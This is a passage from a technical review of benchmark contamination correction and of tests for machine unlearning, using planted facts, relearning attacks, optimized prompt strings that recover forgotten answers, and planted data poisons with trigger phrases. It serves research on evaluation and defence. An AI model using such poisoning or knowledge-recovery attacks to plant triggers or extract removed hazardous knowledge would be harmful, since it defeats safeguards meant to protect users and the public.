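Wei and colleagues found a related effect within a single format. WinoGrande questions come in pairs that differ by a word or so and have opposite answers. For example, "The suitcase didn't fit in the locker because the ___ was too big" needs "suitcase", and the same sentence with "small" needs "locker". Wei and colleagues planted only one question from each pair. The models then did worse on the other question in the pair than on questions from pairs they had never seen, probably because they repeated the memorized answer. Replacing a leaked question with a slightly altered version may therefore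 lead to an underestimate of the model's ability.

### Tests that require a written solution

Choosing an answer takes only a small shift in probabilities, but writing out a solution takes a long run of correct tokens. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) planted up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which contains 5,000 competition problems with solutions, and trained a separate model for each number of copies. With up to 10 copies, the models scored about as badly as models trained without the test set. At around 100 copies, the scores jumped to the maximum.

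The loss on the test set changed at much lower doses. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve to the clean models and estimated that no amount of computing power would bring their loss below 3.59 per token. Almost all the models trained on one or more copies of the test set were below that. An audit can therefore use loss to detect a leak too small to change the score.

The high scores came from recitation. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, no model solved more than 0.04% of them. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1, which makes the output more random, also roughly halved the scores of models trained on at most 10 copies of the problems and cut the highest scores by a factor of up to 40.

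A model reproduces a solution with probability e^(−L), where L is the sum of the losses on the solution's tokens. If the loss settles at 0.02 per token, the probability is 14% for a 100-token solution and 0.03% for a 400-token one. In the most heavily contaminated models, the loss fell so quickly along the solution that the sum stayed small, and these models could reproduce solutions of any length.

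Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems lowered the test loss of models with fewer than 10 copies and raised it for models with more. A drop in score after such fine-tuning may therefore mean that the model is forgetting leaked answers. The experiment also revealed a flaw in widely used scoring software, which marked only about 70% of the official solutions as correct until the researchers and the software's developers fixed it.

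These models had at most 344 million parameters and could solve almost none of the problems without having memorized the solutions. A current model can solve many such problems by itself and might use a partly remembered solution as a hint, which this experiment could not test. Rewording the questions is still a natural check for larger models, but the new wording may be easier or harder than the old one, in which case the change in score reflects both the leak and the difference in difficulty.

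### Four estimates of the clean score

Wei and colleagues propose keeping the original questions and correcting the score. Let yᵢ be 1 if the model answered question i correctly and 0 if it didn't. The method needs up to two predictions for each question: mᵢ, the probability that it leaked, and cᵢ, the probability that the model would have answered it correctly without the leak. For a benchmark of n questions, the four estimates are

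raw score = (1/n) × Σ yᵢ

weighted score = Σ (1 − mᵢ) × yᵢ / Σ (1 − mᵢ)

predicted score = (1/n) × Σ cᵢ

combined score = (1/n) × Σ [mᵢ × cᵢ + (1 − mᵢ) × yᵢ]

The weighted score gives little weight to questions that probably leaked. The predicted score does not use the model's actual answers. The combined score uses the model's answer where the question looks clean and the prediction where it looks leaked.

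Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, 30 of which leaked, and for now that the developer knows which ones. The model answered all 30 leaked questions and 42 of the 70 clean ones correctly, so its raw score is 72%. Dropping the leaked questions gives 42 / 70 = 60%, which is right only if they were about as hard as the others. If they were harder, and the model would have got only 9 of them right without the leak, the true score is (42 + 9) / 100 = 51%. The combined score is also 51% if the predictor's cᵢ values average 0.3 on the leaked questions. If the predictor doesn't account for the difference in difficulty and the values average 0.6, the combined score is 60% again.

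Now suppose the leaked questions were easy, and the model would have got 27 of them right without the leak. The true score is 69%, so the raw score is only 3 points too high, while dropping the leaked questions gives a score 9 points too low.

Real detectors are rarely certain. To obtain mᵢ, Wei and colleagues start from a membership score such as the loss and apply Platt scaling, which turns a score into a probability through an S-shaped curve:

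m = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × score + b))

They fit a and b to planted and held-out questions. For example, with a = −4 and b = 10, a question with a loss of 2.5 has a 50% chance of having leaked, and one with a loss of 2.0 has an 88% chance. To estimate cᵢ, they fit a second curve of this kind to clean questions, using another language model's confidence in the right answer as the input.

Uncertainty about which questions leaked leaves the corrected score somewhat inflated even if every mᵢ is correct. Consider ten questions with m = 0.5 and c = 0.6. Five leaked, and the model answered all of those correctly, plus three of the other five. Without the leak, it would have got six right. The combined formula gives 10 × 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 8 = 7. This is too high because a correct answer is evidence of a leak, and mᵢ does not depend on the answers. Five of the eight correct answers came from leaked questions,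 so m should be 0.625 for those eight and 0 for the two wrong ones. With these values, the formula gives 6.

### Errors on the paired Hubble models

Wei and colleagues tested the estimates on the pair of Hubble models with 8 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens, where the clean model supplies the true score. They set aside half of the planted and held-out questions, about 4,000, for calibration. From the other half they drew 1,000 simulated tests of 500 questions each, with 30% leaked. In some simulations, the leaked questions were chosen at random. In others, they had at least 64 copies each and came from the easy, medium or hard part of the pool, sorted by the clean model's confidence.

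The table gives the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) on MMLU, in percentage points. The detector was Min-K%++, and the predictions came from Qwen3 8B.

| Estimate | Random, 1 copy | Random, 16 copies | Random, 64 or 256 copies | Easy leaked | Medium leaked | Hard leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 1.8 | 6.4 | 13.1 | 0.5 | 10.3 | 29.2 |
| Weighted | 1.7 | 4.5 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 4.1 | 22.3 |
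| Predicted | 3.5 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 15.5 | 6.1 | 10.5 |
| Combined | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 15.4 |

For random leaks with many copies, the combined estimate reduces an error of 13 points to under 2. With a single copy there is little to correct, and correcting makes the score slightly less accurate.

The method fails badly when easy questions leaked. The raw score is almost exactly right, but the combined estimate is 11.2 points too low. Since only 30% of the questions leaked, the estimate must be roughly 37 points too low on those questions. When hard questions leaked, the combined estimate halves the error, to 15.4 points.

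Those two columns are probably close to the worst case. A raw error of 29.2 points with 30% leaked means the clean model would have got almost none of the hard questions right, fewer than by guessing. This is because the simulation sorts questions by the clean model's own confidence, so "hard" includes questions that this particular model got wrong by chance. Another language model can't predict those chance errors. If questions leaked because they are hard for people, or because they come from a popular textbook, I'd expect smaller errors.

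The weighted estimate fails for a different reason. At 64 or more copies, it is off by 6.4 points, even though Min-K%++ separates leaked from clean MMLU questions almost perfectly, with an AUC that rounds to 1.000. Someone who knew exactly which questions had leaked could drop them and be left with a chance error of only about 1.5 points. The AUC measures only the ranking, and the probabilities were evidently too far from 0 and 1. This is probably because the calibration questions included many with a single copy, which count as leaked but look clean, and so flatten the curve that converts scores to probabilities.

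No estimate was the most accurate in every case. On PopQA, where the model has to write a short factual answer, random leaks with many copies inflated the score by 24.0 points. The combined estimate had an error of 9.1 points, while the predicted score had an error of 1.4. Wei and colleagues also tried an older method that needs no planted questions and sets the detection threshold by a rule of thumb. In most cases it flagged about 60% of the questions as leaked when 30% had leaked. On PIQA and HellaSwag, it did worse than no correction whenever the leaks were random.

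### Ten questions, or none from the benchmark

A developer may not want to give up thousands of questions for calibration. The weighted estimate needs only about ten, provided they cover a range of doses, because Platt scaling fits just two numbers. The predictor of correct answers needs several hundred. The conference version, *Spiking the training data to adjust for test set contamination*, claims only that ten are "typically" enough.

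Ten planted questions don't help with a benchmark that appears after training. For that case, Wei and colleagues calibrated the detector on one kind of text and applied it to another. The table gives the errors of the weighted estimate for random leaks with 64 or 256 copies.

| Calibration | WinoGrande | HellaSwag | MMLU | PIQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 4.6 | 5.8 | 13.1 | 5.3 | 24.0 |
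| Same benchmark, Min-K% | 2.0 | 2.4 | 4.7 | 1.3 | 8.6 |
| Wikipedia passages, Min-K% | 1.4 | 5.4 | 5.5 | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| Wikipedia passages, Min-K%++ | 4.6 | 5.8 | 13.1 | 5.3 | 24.0 |

With Min-K%, planted Wikipedia passages worked nearly as well as MMLU questions for correcting MMLU scores, and better than PopQA questions for correcting PopQA scores. They barely helped on HellaSwag. At one copy per question, calibrating on Wikipedia made all five scores less accurate than the uncorrected scores.

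With Min-K%++, the Wikipedia calibration left the benchmark score unchanged. The weighted formula returns the raw score whenever every question has the same mᵢ, so the detector was presumably no longer distinguishing between questions. Wei and colleagues attribute this to how Min-K%++ rescales its scores, which depends on the dataset. The failure is awkward because Min-K%++ was the better detector on MMLU itself.

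### What the simulation leaves out

All the leaked questions in the simulation were exact copies. Real leaks include translations, forum discussions and reworded versions, and a model could learn an answer from these without its loss on the original wording falling much. The detector would then classify the question as clean, and the score would stay inflated. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest training more paired models with other kinds of leak.

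The simulation also removes random differences between training runs by using the clean model's answers for all questions that neither model trained on, since the clean and planted models sometimes disagree on them. Wei and colleagues argue that a developer has only one model and needs to remove only the effect of the leak. That is fair, but it makes the errors look smaller than they would be against a real retrained model. If two runs disagreed on 20% of the 350 clean questions, equally in both directions, this would add an error of about √70 / 500, or 1.7 points. The error in the best combined results would rise from under 2 points to about 2.5.

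The same substitution hides any effect of the leak on clean questions. Wei and colleagues consider such effects generalization that needs no correction. I find that hard to accept for near-duplicates, because a "clean" question may be a leaked one with a name changed.

### When the share of leaked questions differs

The detector's probabilities are accurate only for benchmarks with the same share of leaked questions as the calibration set. Wei and colleagues fitted the ten-question version to a calibration set balanced across doses, but 30% of the questions in their simulated tests had leaked.

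The adjustment is simple if the developer knows both shares. Let q be the share in the calibration set and r the share in the benchmark. Then

m / (1 − m), adjusted = m / (1 − m) × [r / (1 − r)] / [q / (1 − q)]

Suppose a question has m = 0.80, or odds of 4 to 1, after calibration on a set where half the questions leaked. If 30% of the benchmark leaked, the odds fall to 4 × 0.43 = 1.7, and m becomes 0.63. If only 5% leaked, m becomes 0.17. With c = 0.4, the combined formula deducts 0.48 points from a correct answer at m = 0.80 but only 0.10 at m = 0.17. In the 5% case, a developer who skipped the adjustment would therefore deduct almost five times as much as they should.

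Usually nobody knows r, but the detector can estimate it. If it flags a share f of the benchmark, and planted and held-out questions show its true and false positive rates, then

r = (f − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

If a detector finds 80% of leaked questions at a 5% false positive rate and flags 55 of a benchmark's 200 questions, the estimated share of leaked questions is r = (0.275 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 30%.

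Both formulas assume that the leaked questions in the benchmark have about the same mix of doses as the planted ones. If the planted questions had 64 copies and the real leaks had four, the detector would miss most of the real leaks and r would come out too low. The error in the corrected score would be limited, though, because four copies inflate the score less. An accurate corrected score doesn't prove that the probabilities were right. The combined formula tends to correct too little when the detector is unsure, and probabilities that are too high increase the correction, so the two errors can cancel.

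### Safety benchmarks

A five-point error on a safety benchmark is worse in one direction than the other, whereas on a mathematics benchmark both directions are about equally bad. Which direction is worse depends on what a high score on the safety benchmark means.

On benchmarks that test whether a model refuses harmful requests, a high score suggests the model is safe. If the test prompts leaked together with model refusals, the raw score makes the model look safer than it is, so the cautious choice is to use the lowest plausible estimate. Other benchmarks, such as WMDP, test for knowledge related to weapons, so a high score is a warning sign and correcting it too far down could understate the risk.

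Suppose a company's policy requires extra safeguards for any model that scores at least 60% on a test of dangerous knowledge. A model scores 72%, and the combined estimate of its true score is 51%. If the model could have answered the leaked questions anyway, that estimate might be 11 points too low, as it was on MMLU, and the true score would be 62%. If wrongly omitting the safeguards is ten times as bad as wrongly adding them, the company should add them whenever the chance of a true score of at least 60% exceeds 1 in 11. Because it is so uncertain which questions leaked, an estimate of 51% doesn't justify omitting the safeguards.

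The raw score also matters because a leaked answer about a pathogen is still in the released model, and a user may be able to extract it. The corrected score estimates what the model would know if the questions had not leaked, so it is a better guide to the model's knowledge of the rest of the subject than to its knowledge of the leaked answers. Even the raw score can be too low if the questions leaked in one format and the test uses another, as with WinoGrande, so the company should ask them in more than one format.

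## Checking whether unlearning removed planted knowledge

To measure how much knowledge an unlearning method removed, a researcher can plant facts at a known dose and compare the planted model's scores before and after unlearning with the paired clean model's. The planted pool also contains facts closely related to the forgotten ones, such as biographies written from the same template. The researcher can set some of these aside as a retain set to check whether unlearning damages the model's knowledge of them.

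A simple measure puts the three scores together:

fraction removed = (before − after) / (before − clean)

"Before" and "after" are the planted model's accuracy on the forget set before and after unlearning, and "clean" is the clean model's accuracy on the same questions. Suppose these are 95%, 35% and 30%. The fraction removed is 60 / 65, or 92%. Suppose the researcher then briefly retrains the unlearned model on other planted facts, and its accuracy on the forget set rises to 75%. With 75% as the "after" score, the fraction removed is 20 / 65, or 31%. Unless the retraining itself taught the answers, most of the knowledge was still in the weights.

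A score above 100% shows that unlearning was incomplete. If accuracy fell to 10%, the formula would give 131%, but a model that does worse than the clean one is avoiding the right answers. It can only do that if its weights still hold some information about those answers, which an attacker could use.

The measure is also unreliable for facts that the model barely learned. If planting raised accuracy from 30% to 36%, chance errors in the three scores could easily exceed the six-point gain in the denominator. Even in the example above, the 92% is uncertain by about ±19 points with 100 questions per model, and by about ±6 points with 1,000.

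The same formula applies to the neighbours, where the result should be zero. If accuracy on them drops from 95% to 69%, unlearning has removed 40% of the knowledge it should have kept.

### Three methods on the Hubble models

Wei and colleagues ran such a test on the largest Hubble model, with 8 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens. They used passages from little-read books and the invented biographies, and divided each into three sets:

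- Unlearn: half of the items planted 256 times, which the method should remove
- Keep: the other half of those items, which the method should leave intact
- Unseen: the held-out items

The measure for the passages was the probability that the model gave to the text. For the biographies, it was how often the model picked the right detail from a list when the prompt contained everything before that detail. A perfect method would bring the model down to the clean model's level on the Unlearn set and change nothing else.

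Wei and colleagues tried three unlearning methods. RMU disturbs the model's internal activity on text from the forget set while training the model to preserve it on other text. Representation Rerouting (RR) similarly pushes the internal activity on unwanted text away from what it was. SatImp directly lowers the probability of the forget set, giving some tokens more weight than others. All three methods also need examples of text to preserve, so they used general text from Wikipedia. They searched over many settings for each method.

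None of the methods reached the target, though SatImp came closest. All of them moved the model towards the clean model on the Unlearn set but made it worse on the Keep set and on other test text. Wei and colleagues conclude that current methods still erase knowledge of a whole kind of text instead of only the selected items.

Wei and colleagues repeated the test with the Keep set in place of the Wikipedia text. This identified the neighbours to protect, but the general pattern of damage stayed the same, and RMU and RR did worse.

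A developer who checked only general benchmarks could easily miss this kind of damage. If a hospital asks for one patient's record to be removed and the model also loses half of what it knew about other patients, its score on a test of general knowledge would probably not change. However, the Hubble test is hard because every target was planted at the highest dose.

### Facts with more copies are harder to remove

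Dose affects unlearning as well as memorization. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained four GPT-2-style models, with 20 to 210 million parameters, on biographies of 10,000 invented people. They included ten times as many biographies for a sixth of the people, giving the same facts in different words. Training made about 100 passes over the data, so each fact about these people appeared roughly 1,000 times and each fact about the others roughly 100 times. They also trained the models to answer questions about half of the people, and the models could then answer about 80% of the questions about the other half.

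Krishnan and colleagues then unlearned one kind of fact, such as people's employers, using only questions and answers. They tested the model with questions and by having it complete sentences from a biography. One of their methods was gradient ascent, which trains the model to raise its loss on the forget set. In the smallest model, it brought accuracy on the questions below 20% for both the frequent and the infrequent people. On the biography sentences, however, accuracy stayed about 20 points higher for the frequent people, a difference that an auditor who only asked questions would have missed.

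The gap between the two tests widened in the larger models, which stopped answering the questions but completed more of the biographies. Another method trained the model to reply "I don't know", but the model's accuracy on the biography sentences never fell below 98%, so the method had removed almost none of the planted knowledge.

They found a similar pattern for real facts in OLMo-7B. They counted how often pairs such as a country and its capital occurred close together in the model's public corpus, then had the model unlearn either 100 frequent pairs or 100 infrequent ones. The frequent group had at least 100 times the typical count of the infrequent group. For the same loss of general ability, the frequent facts were harder to remove. Where the model stopped giving the right answer, its score on a true-or-false version of the question was still at least 99%.

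The experiment with invented people is better evidence that frequency is the cause. A famous capital also appears in many other contexts, such as films, football clubs and train timetables, which might make it harder to remove even with the same number of direct mentions. Invented people differ only in the number of biographies. But these models are tiny, and they saw even the "infrequent" facts about 100 times, so the experiment is weak evidence about facts that a model saw four times.

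Researchers should therefore report the fraction removed separately for each dose. If a method removes 97% of the knowledge at 16 copies and 60% at 256, an average would understate removal at the lower dose and overstate it at the higher one.

### Planting knowledge in chosen weights

Every test so far measures what the model outputs. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted personal data of invented people in weights they had picked beforehand, to check whether unlearning changes those weights.

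The researchers started from OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and trained them further on a mixture of ordinary text, documents about 1,200 invented people, and questions about those people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own randomly chosen 5% of the weights available for this purpose. Training on a document about a person updated only the weights assigned to that person's group, while training on ordinary text updated all the weights. Three groups supplied the forget set and the other three supplied the retain set.

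After unlearning, each weight gets a score for how much it changed, or for how far the change reversed the effect of planting. The AUC is the chance that a random weight from the forget groups' share scores higher than a random weight from elsewhere. Boglioni and colleagues computed several such scores and used the best one for each method. For email addresses in the smaller model, the most precise of three existing methods was SimNPO, which trains the model to make the unwanted answers less likely. Its AUC was 0.515, so its changes were hardly related to where the knowledge was. An "oracle" method that was given the right weights and could change only those reached 0.915.

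A low AUC alone does not show that a method changed the wrong weights. Suppose a method erased the addresses by changing only a tenth of the right weights and no others. An AUC based on the size of the changes would be just 0.55, because the other nine tenths would be unchanged and therefore tied with the weights outside the right set.

Boglioni and colleagues therefore tried to recover the knowledge. They fine-tuned the unlearned models to answer questions about other people whom the models had memorized, then prompted them 200 times for each of 100 forgotten people. Models unlearned with AlphaEdit and MemFlex, the two methods that first try to locate the knowledge, leaked many of the email addresses. Models unlearned with SimNPO leaked fewer, and those unlearned with the oracle leaked the fewest. This supports the idea that changing the right weights makes removal last, but the results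 aren't consistent. SimNPO and the oracle resisted the attack about equally well for numerical details, and the larger model leaked no phone numbers after unlearning with MemFlex.

Leak counts for email addresses also need a baseline. An address often contains the person's name, so a model with 200 attempts might guess a few it never learned. Running the same attack on a model that never trained on these people's data would show how many addresses can be guessed.

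LACUNA is easier than Hubble in one way, because its forget and retain sets contain different kinds of detail, for example email addresses to forget and phone numbers to keep. Boglioni and colleagues chose this pairing after some methods did badly in early trials where both sets contained the same kind. LACUNA is also artificial, since ordinary training doesn't confine a fact to 5% of the weights. It is mainly useful for catching methods that score well by suppressing an answer elsewhere in the network.

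### Retraining as a test of removal

A relearning test checks whether brief fine-tuning brings the forgotten answers back. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) cite a result from Łucki and colleagues in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*. After unlearning with RMU, a model correctly answered 29.9% of a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, compared with 25% for guessing. Fine-tuning on five examples from the retain set raised this to 62.4%, close to the 64.4% it scored before unlearning.

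In the simplest versions of the test, researchers retrain the model on the forgotten facts and measure how quickly it learns them. It is hard to say how fast the model must learn to show that unlearning failed, and the model will know the facts after retraining whether or not unlearning worked. Deeb and Roger avoided both problems by using facts that don't help a model guess one another. They divided each set into five parts of 157 facts each, unlearned all five, retrained on four and tested on the fifth.

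They also checked the test itself, with two experiments that amount to planting. In the first, they retrained a model that had never seen their set of random birthdays. Its accuracy on the fifth part, which was left out of the retraining, reached at most 31.2%. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so the retraining taught the model almost nothing about those birthdays.

In the second, they built a model that was certain to retain knowledge after unlearning. They fine-tuned only the first half of its layers on random birthdays, until it answered 98% of the questions correctly. Then they froze those layers and unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half. Accuracy dropped to 35% on these birthdays and was 82% on the ones to be kept. The first half still had to contain the unlearned birthdays because it had not changed, and retraining on other birthdays quickly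 brought accuracy on them back to 83%.

The test still can't prove that knowledge is gone. Deeb and Roger expect that it could fail if unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the network, since restoring some facts would then not help restore the others. The result also depends on the training settings. They tested a model designed to resist fine-tuning, and had to try many learning rates and training lengths before its accuracy matched that of the original model after the same training. A tester who tried only one learning rate might have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone.

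Deeb and Roger report their results as a recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. The rate doesn't adjust for guessing, so subtracting it from one doesn't give the fraction removed. Suppose the original model scores 80% and a clean model would score 30%. A recovery rate of 88% then means the unlearned model scores about 70%, and the fraction removed is 10 / 50, or about 20%.

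### When retraining teaches the answer

Feng and colleagues object that relearning tests may teach a model new knowledge and then count it as knowledge the model failed to forget. They turned TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 made-up authors, into 2,000 multiple-choice questions and fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100 to 500 of them. Phi-1.5 is older than TOFU, so its original training data could not have included these authors. Yet its accuracy on questions about other authors in the set rose considerably. The questions must therefore share patterns that help a model guess. In many multiple-choice sets, for example, the right answer tends to be the longest one.

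They make a similar point about attacks that don't change the model's weights but search for a string of text that brings back forgotten answers. In one such attack, the string had 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, enough to encode about 1,500 bits. The answers to 55% of roughly 1,300 four-way questions amount to about 1,430 bits, so the string could in principle contain them. In practice, a string optimized on fewer than ten questions can't contain answers that the attacker has no access to. But this attack also uses the original model to guide the search, which could add information to the string. When Feng and colleagues optimized a string on a model that they had overtrained on the test questions, the string raised the accuracy of a copy without that training from 39.9% to 53.8%.

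The risk raised in the objection is real, but it doesn't overturn Deeb and Roger's main result. Their random birthdays passed the control that TOFU failed. They had no model that lacked their facts from pretraining, so for those facts they had to argue that new learning was unlikely based on which facts they chose. With planted facts, a researcher can measure new learning by retraining the clean model in the same way. The table shows two possible outcomes of the invented example from the start of this section.

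| Model | Before retraining | After retraining, case A | After retraining, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, without unlearning | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Planted, then unlearned | 35% | 75% | 75% |
| Clean | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Fraction removed | 92% | 36% | 80% |

After retraining, the unlearned model recovers to 75% in both cases. In case A, the clean model gains only 10 points, so most of the recovery comes from knowledge that was still in the unlearned model's weights. In case B, the clean model does almost as well as the unlearned one, so the unlearned model learned most of the answers during retraining, and unlearning had removed much more than one would conclude from the raw score.

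A researcher without a clean model can test the unlearned model on held-out items. If its accuracy on these rises from 30% to 40% after retraining, better guessing probably accounts for about 10 points of any recovery on the forgotten facts. But held-out items won't show whether the retraining documents taught a particular forgotten fact, as when a document about one planted alga mentions the pigment of another. Only a clean model's score on that fact would show this.

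Unlearning can also teach a model the information it is meant to remove. One method that Deeb and Roger tested trains the model on every wrong option of a multiple-choice question, which reveals the right option by elimination. To check for this, the researcher can apply both the unlearning and the retraining to the clean model. If that model can then answer the questions, it learned the answers from the unlearning.

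### Checking several kinds of question

Feng and colleagues also found that the result depends on how the model gives its answer. The optimized string brought accuracy on the biology questions to 53.9% when the model chose a letter, but only 26.3% when it had to write the answer. Retraining restored the model's ability to choose the right letter after either of two unlearning methods, but after one of those methods it didn't restore the model's preference for the right answer's text. They recommend reporting results for several formats and limiting how much information an attack may add.

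Unlearning is also harder to check in models that write out their reasoning. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on 60 invented authors, each with a distinctive phrase, and then unlearned the phrases. Given the first six tokens of a phrase, the model completed it in 60% of its final answers, but the full phrase appeared in 83% of its reasoning traces. This gap seems to suggest that the reasoning reveals knowledge missing from the answers.

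Li and colleagues then replaced the reasoning with a short neutral sentence, without changing the weights, and the share of answers with the phrase fell to 37%. When they repeated the experiment with a different random seed, the same replacement raised the share to 100%. On a second model, most outputs lacked the marker that ends the reasoning, so the software recorded almost no leak in the reasoning even though the phrase was in every answer. These are small experiments with fine-tuned canaries, but they show that a difference between two ways of asking doesn't measure how much planted knowledge remains in the weights. Running the same procedure on a clean model would at least show how much of the difference arises without any planted knowledge.

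Auditors can also test the unlearning metrics themselves. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) provides more than 450 models for which the correct verdict is known, so researchers can check which metrics are accurate.

### Planted in pretraining or added by fine-tuning

Most tests with invented facts, including TOFU, add the facts by fine-tuning an already trained model. This takes much less compute than pretraining. Researchers also know how much the model was trained on the facts, and they can use the original model as a clean comparison. But results on facts added this way may overstate how well unlearning works.

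The clearest sign of this comes from the birthdays that Deeb and Roger fine-tuned into a model. Every unlearning method had a recovery rate of at least 88% on facts from pretraining, but on the birthdays the rate was high only with RMU and below 35% with the other two methods. If the original model answered nearly every question, a model that had never seen the birthdays would have a recovery rate of about 32%. The two methods had therefore removed almost everything the test could detect.

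Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse, and recommend testing unlearning on knowledge from pretraining. Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) used 28,600 Wikidata facts that they labelled by popularity, and also report in *Anatomy of Unlearning* that pretrained and fine-tuned models respond differently to unlearning.

The birthdays also differ from the other facts in being random and unconnected to anything else in the model's training. A date that appears in histories, biographies and news reports may be harder to remove for that reason alone. Running the same relearning test on random facts planted during pretraining would separate the two explanations. The Hubble biographies would suit this test because they include random identification numbers and come with a clean model. If unlearning removes those numbers as easily as it removed the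 birthdays, randomness is the likelier explanation. If the numbers come back after retraining, it is more likely that the birthdays were easy to remove because the model learned them in fine-tuning.

Researchers who want more control can make all of the training data artificial. Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) do this in *Behemoth* to study how the distribution of the training data affects later edits to a model. They find that restricting an edit to a simpler change of the weights sometimes makes it more effective. However, a model trained only on artificial data doesn't learn ordinary language, so researchers can't use it to check whether unlearning damages language ability.

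### Planted poisons

A researcher can also poison the training data and see whether unlearning removes the planted behaviour. Scoring is easy, because a clean model almost never shows the behaviour. If a trigger phrase produces gibberish in 98% of replies before unlearning, 20% afterwards and 0% in the clean model, unlearning has removed about 80% of the behaviour.

*Delta-Influence* (2024) cites work by Pawelczyk and colleagues showing that unlearning has difficulty with strong poisons such as Witches' Brew. That attack makes small changes to training examples so that the model gets one chosen input wrong. It is a demanding test of unlearning because each poisoned example looks almost normal and none contains the misbehaviour.

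Poisons can also test unlearning when the developer has found only some of the bad data, a case that privacy tests rarely cover. Schoepf and Foster (2024) note in *Potion* that retraining from scratch is then no longer the gold standard, because the model relearns the trigger from the poison that nobody found. Their method for this case lowers accuracy by 1.41% on average, compared with 5.68% for the method it builds on.

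The same could happen with hazardous knowledge, since a developer is unlikely to find every document that contains it. A researcher can simulate this by planting 64 documents about an invented procedure and giving the unlearning team only 32 of them. A model retrained without those 32 would still learn the procedure from the other 32, so the right reference is the paired clean model, which was trained on none of the 64.

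An unlearning method that removes poisons won't necessarily remove facts, because a trigger is one simple rule, while a set of facts consists of many separate answers.

### Limits of the retraining standard

Under the strict definition, unlearning succeeds only if nobody can distinguish the resulting model from one trained without the forget set. Two recent papers argue that this standard may be impossible to meet, or that nobody could verify whether a method had met it.

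Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, consider local methods, which use only the forget set. Take two models that trained on the same data in a different order. They end up with slightly different weights. Yu and colleagues prove, for a simple linear model, that gradient ascent makes this difference grow exponentially. If Δ₀ is the difference in weights at the start, then after t steps it is

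Δₜ = (I + M)ᵗ × Δ₀

where I leaves the difference as it was and M depends on the forget set and the step size. In directions that affect predictions on the forget set, each step multiplies the difference by a number greater than 1. If that number is 1.1 and the predictions differ by 0.01 at first, they differ by about 1.2 after 50 steps. Both models have the same forget set and so the same target, but they can't both end up close to it.

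They then fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on four datasets in different orders, and unlearned the one that had taught the models to refuse harmful requests. Unlearning was usually slowest when that dataset had come last. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, one round of gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of the refusals by 7.9 when the dataset had come first, but by only 0.18 when it had come last. This is a reason to spread planted copies over the whole training run, since facts planted only at the start might make an unlearning method look better than it is.

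The proof does not cover methods that also use the retain set, or training procedures designed to make later removal possible. It therefore does not apply to the three methods in the Hubble test, which all used other text as a retain set. Passing a planted test is also a weaker requirement than meeting the strict definition, because two unlearned models can give different outputs for many inputs even when neither contains more knowledge of the forgotten facts than the clean model.

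The other argument is that a measurement can miss a complete deletion. Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, trained 502 models on two datasets, leaving out single training examples. These deletions were complete because the models had never seen the examples. But a membership test on the models' outputs missed many of the deletions at the permitted rate of false alarms. For 7.8% of the examples, the test detected the deletion only when it used more of the model's internal activity.

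Luo and colleagues also show how a partial deletion can be mistaken for a complete one. Suppose examples 1 and 2 should be deleted, and a test scores how strongly the model's behaviour indicates that both are gone. The researcher checks that the score stays low for a model that has lost examples 3 and 4 instead. This check is too easy, because a score that reacts only to the loss of example 1 would also pass. The researcher should also try models that have lost 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. For some models, a score that is a weighted sum of the measurements can't pass all of these checks. If the measurements after deleting both examples lie exactly halfway between those for the two partial deletions, the score does too, so it can't be high when the scores for the partial deletions are low.

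This is a serious problem for a request to delete one ordinary document, which may have left hardly any trace. It is less serious for planted facts at a high dose, where the planted and clean models give very different answers. Even then, a researcher should unlearn only half of the forget set in one copy of the model and check that the test detects the incomplete removal.

### A protocol with pass criteria fixed in advance

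A tester who sets the criteria after seeing the results can nearly always find a format or a learning rate that makes a method look good. The following protocol therefore sets the criteria before anyone runs the unlearning. The thresholds are illustrative, and a developer might want stricter ones.

1. **Plant the facts during pretraining.** Use at least three doses, spread the copies over the run, and choose facts that give no clue to one another. Randomly assign the items at each dose to a forget set and a keep set, and hold out others entirely. Divide the forget set at random into parts A and B.

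2. **Check the starting point.** At each dose, the planted model must beat the clean one by at least 50 points on the forget set. If it doesn't, the test can't say anything about that dose.

3. **Separate the teams.** The team that runs the unlearning gets the forget set but not the test questions or the keep set. In a second round, it gets only half of the documents about each fact.

4. **Ask in several formats.** Include written answers, multiple choice and completion of the original text.

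5. **Retrain on part A and test on part B.** Use a range of learning rates and training lengths written down beforehand. Put the clean model and the original planted model through the same retraining, and take the highest score for each, because the best of many noisy results is too high for all of them.

6. **Test the test.** A model that hides the facts in frozen layers must fail, and so must one that has unlearned only half of them. If either passes, discard the results.

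7. **Apply the criteria.** The method passes if, at every dose and in every format, the fraction removed after retraining is at least 90% at the lower end of its confidence interval. The fraction removed from the keep set must be at most 5%, and general benchmark scores must fall by no more than one point.

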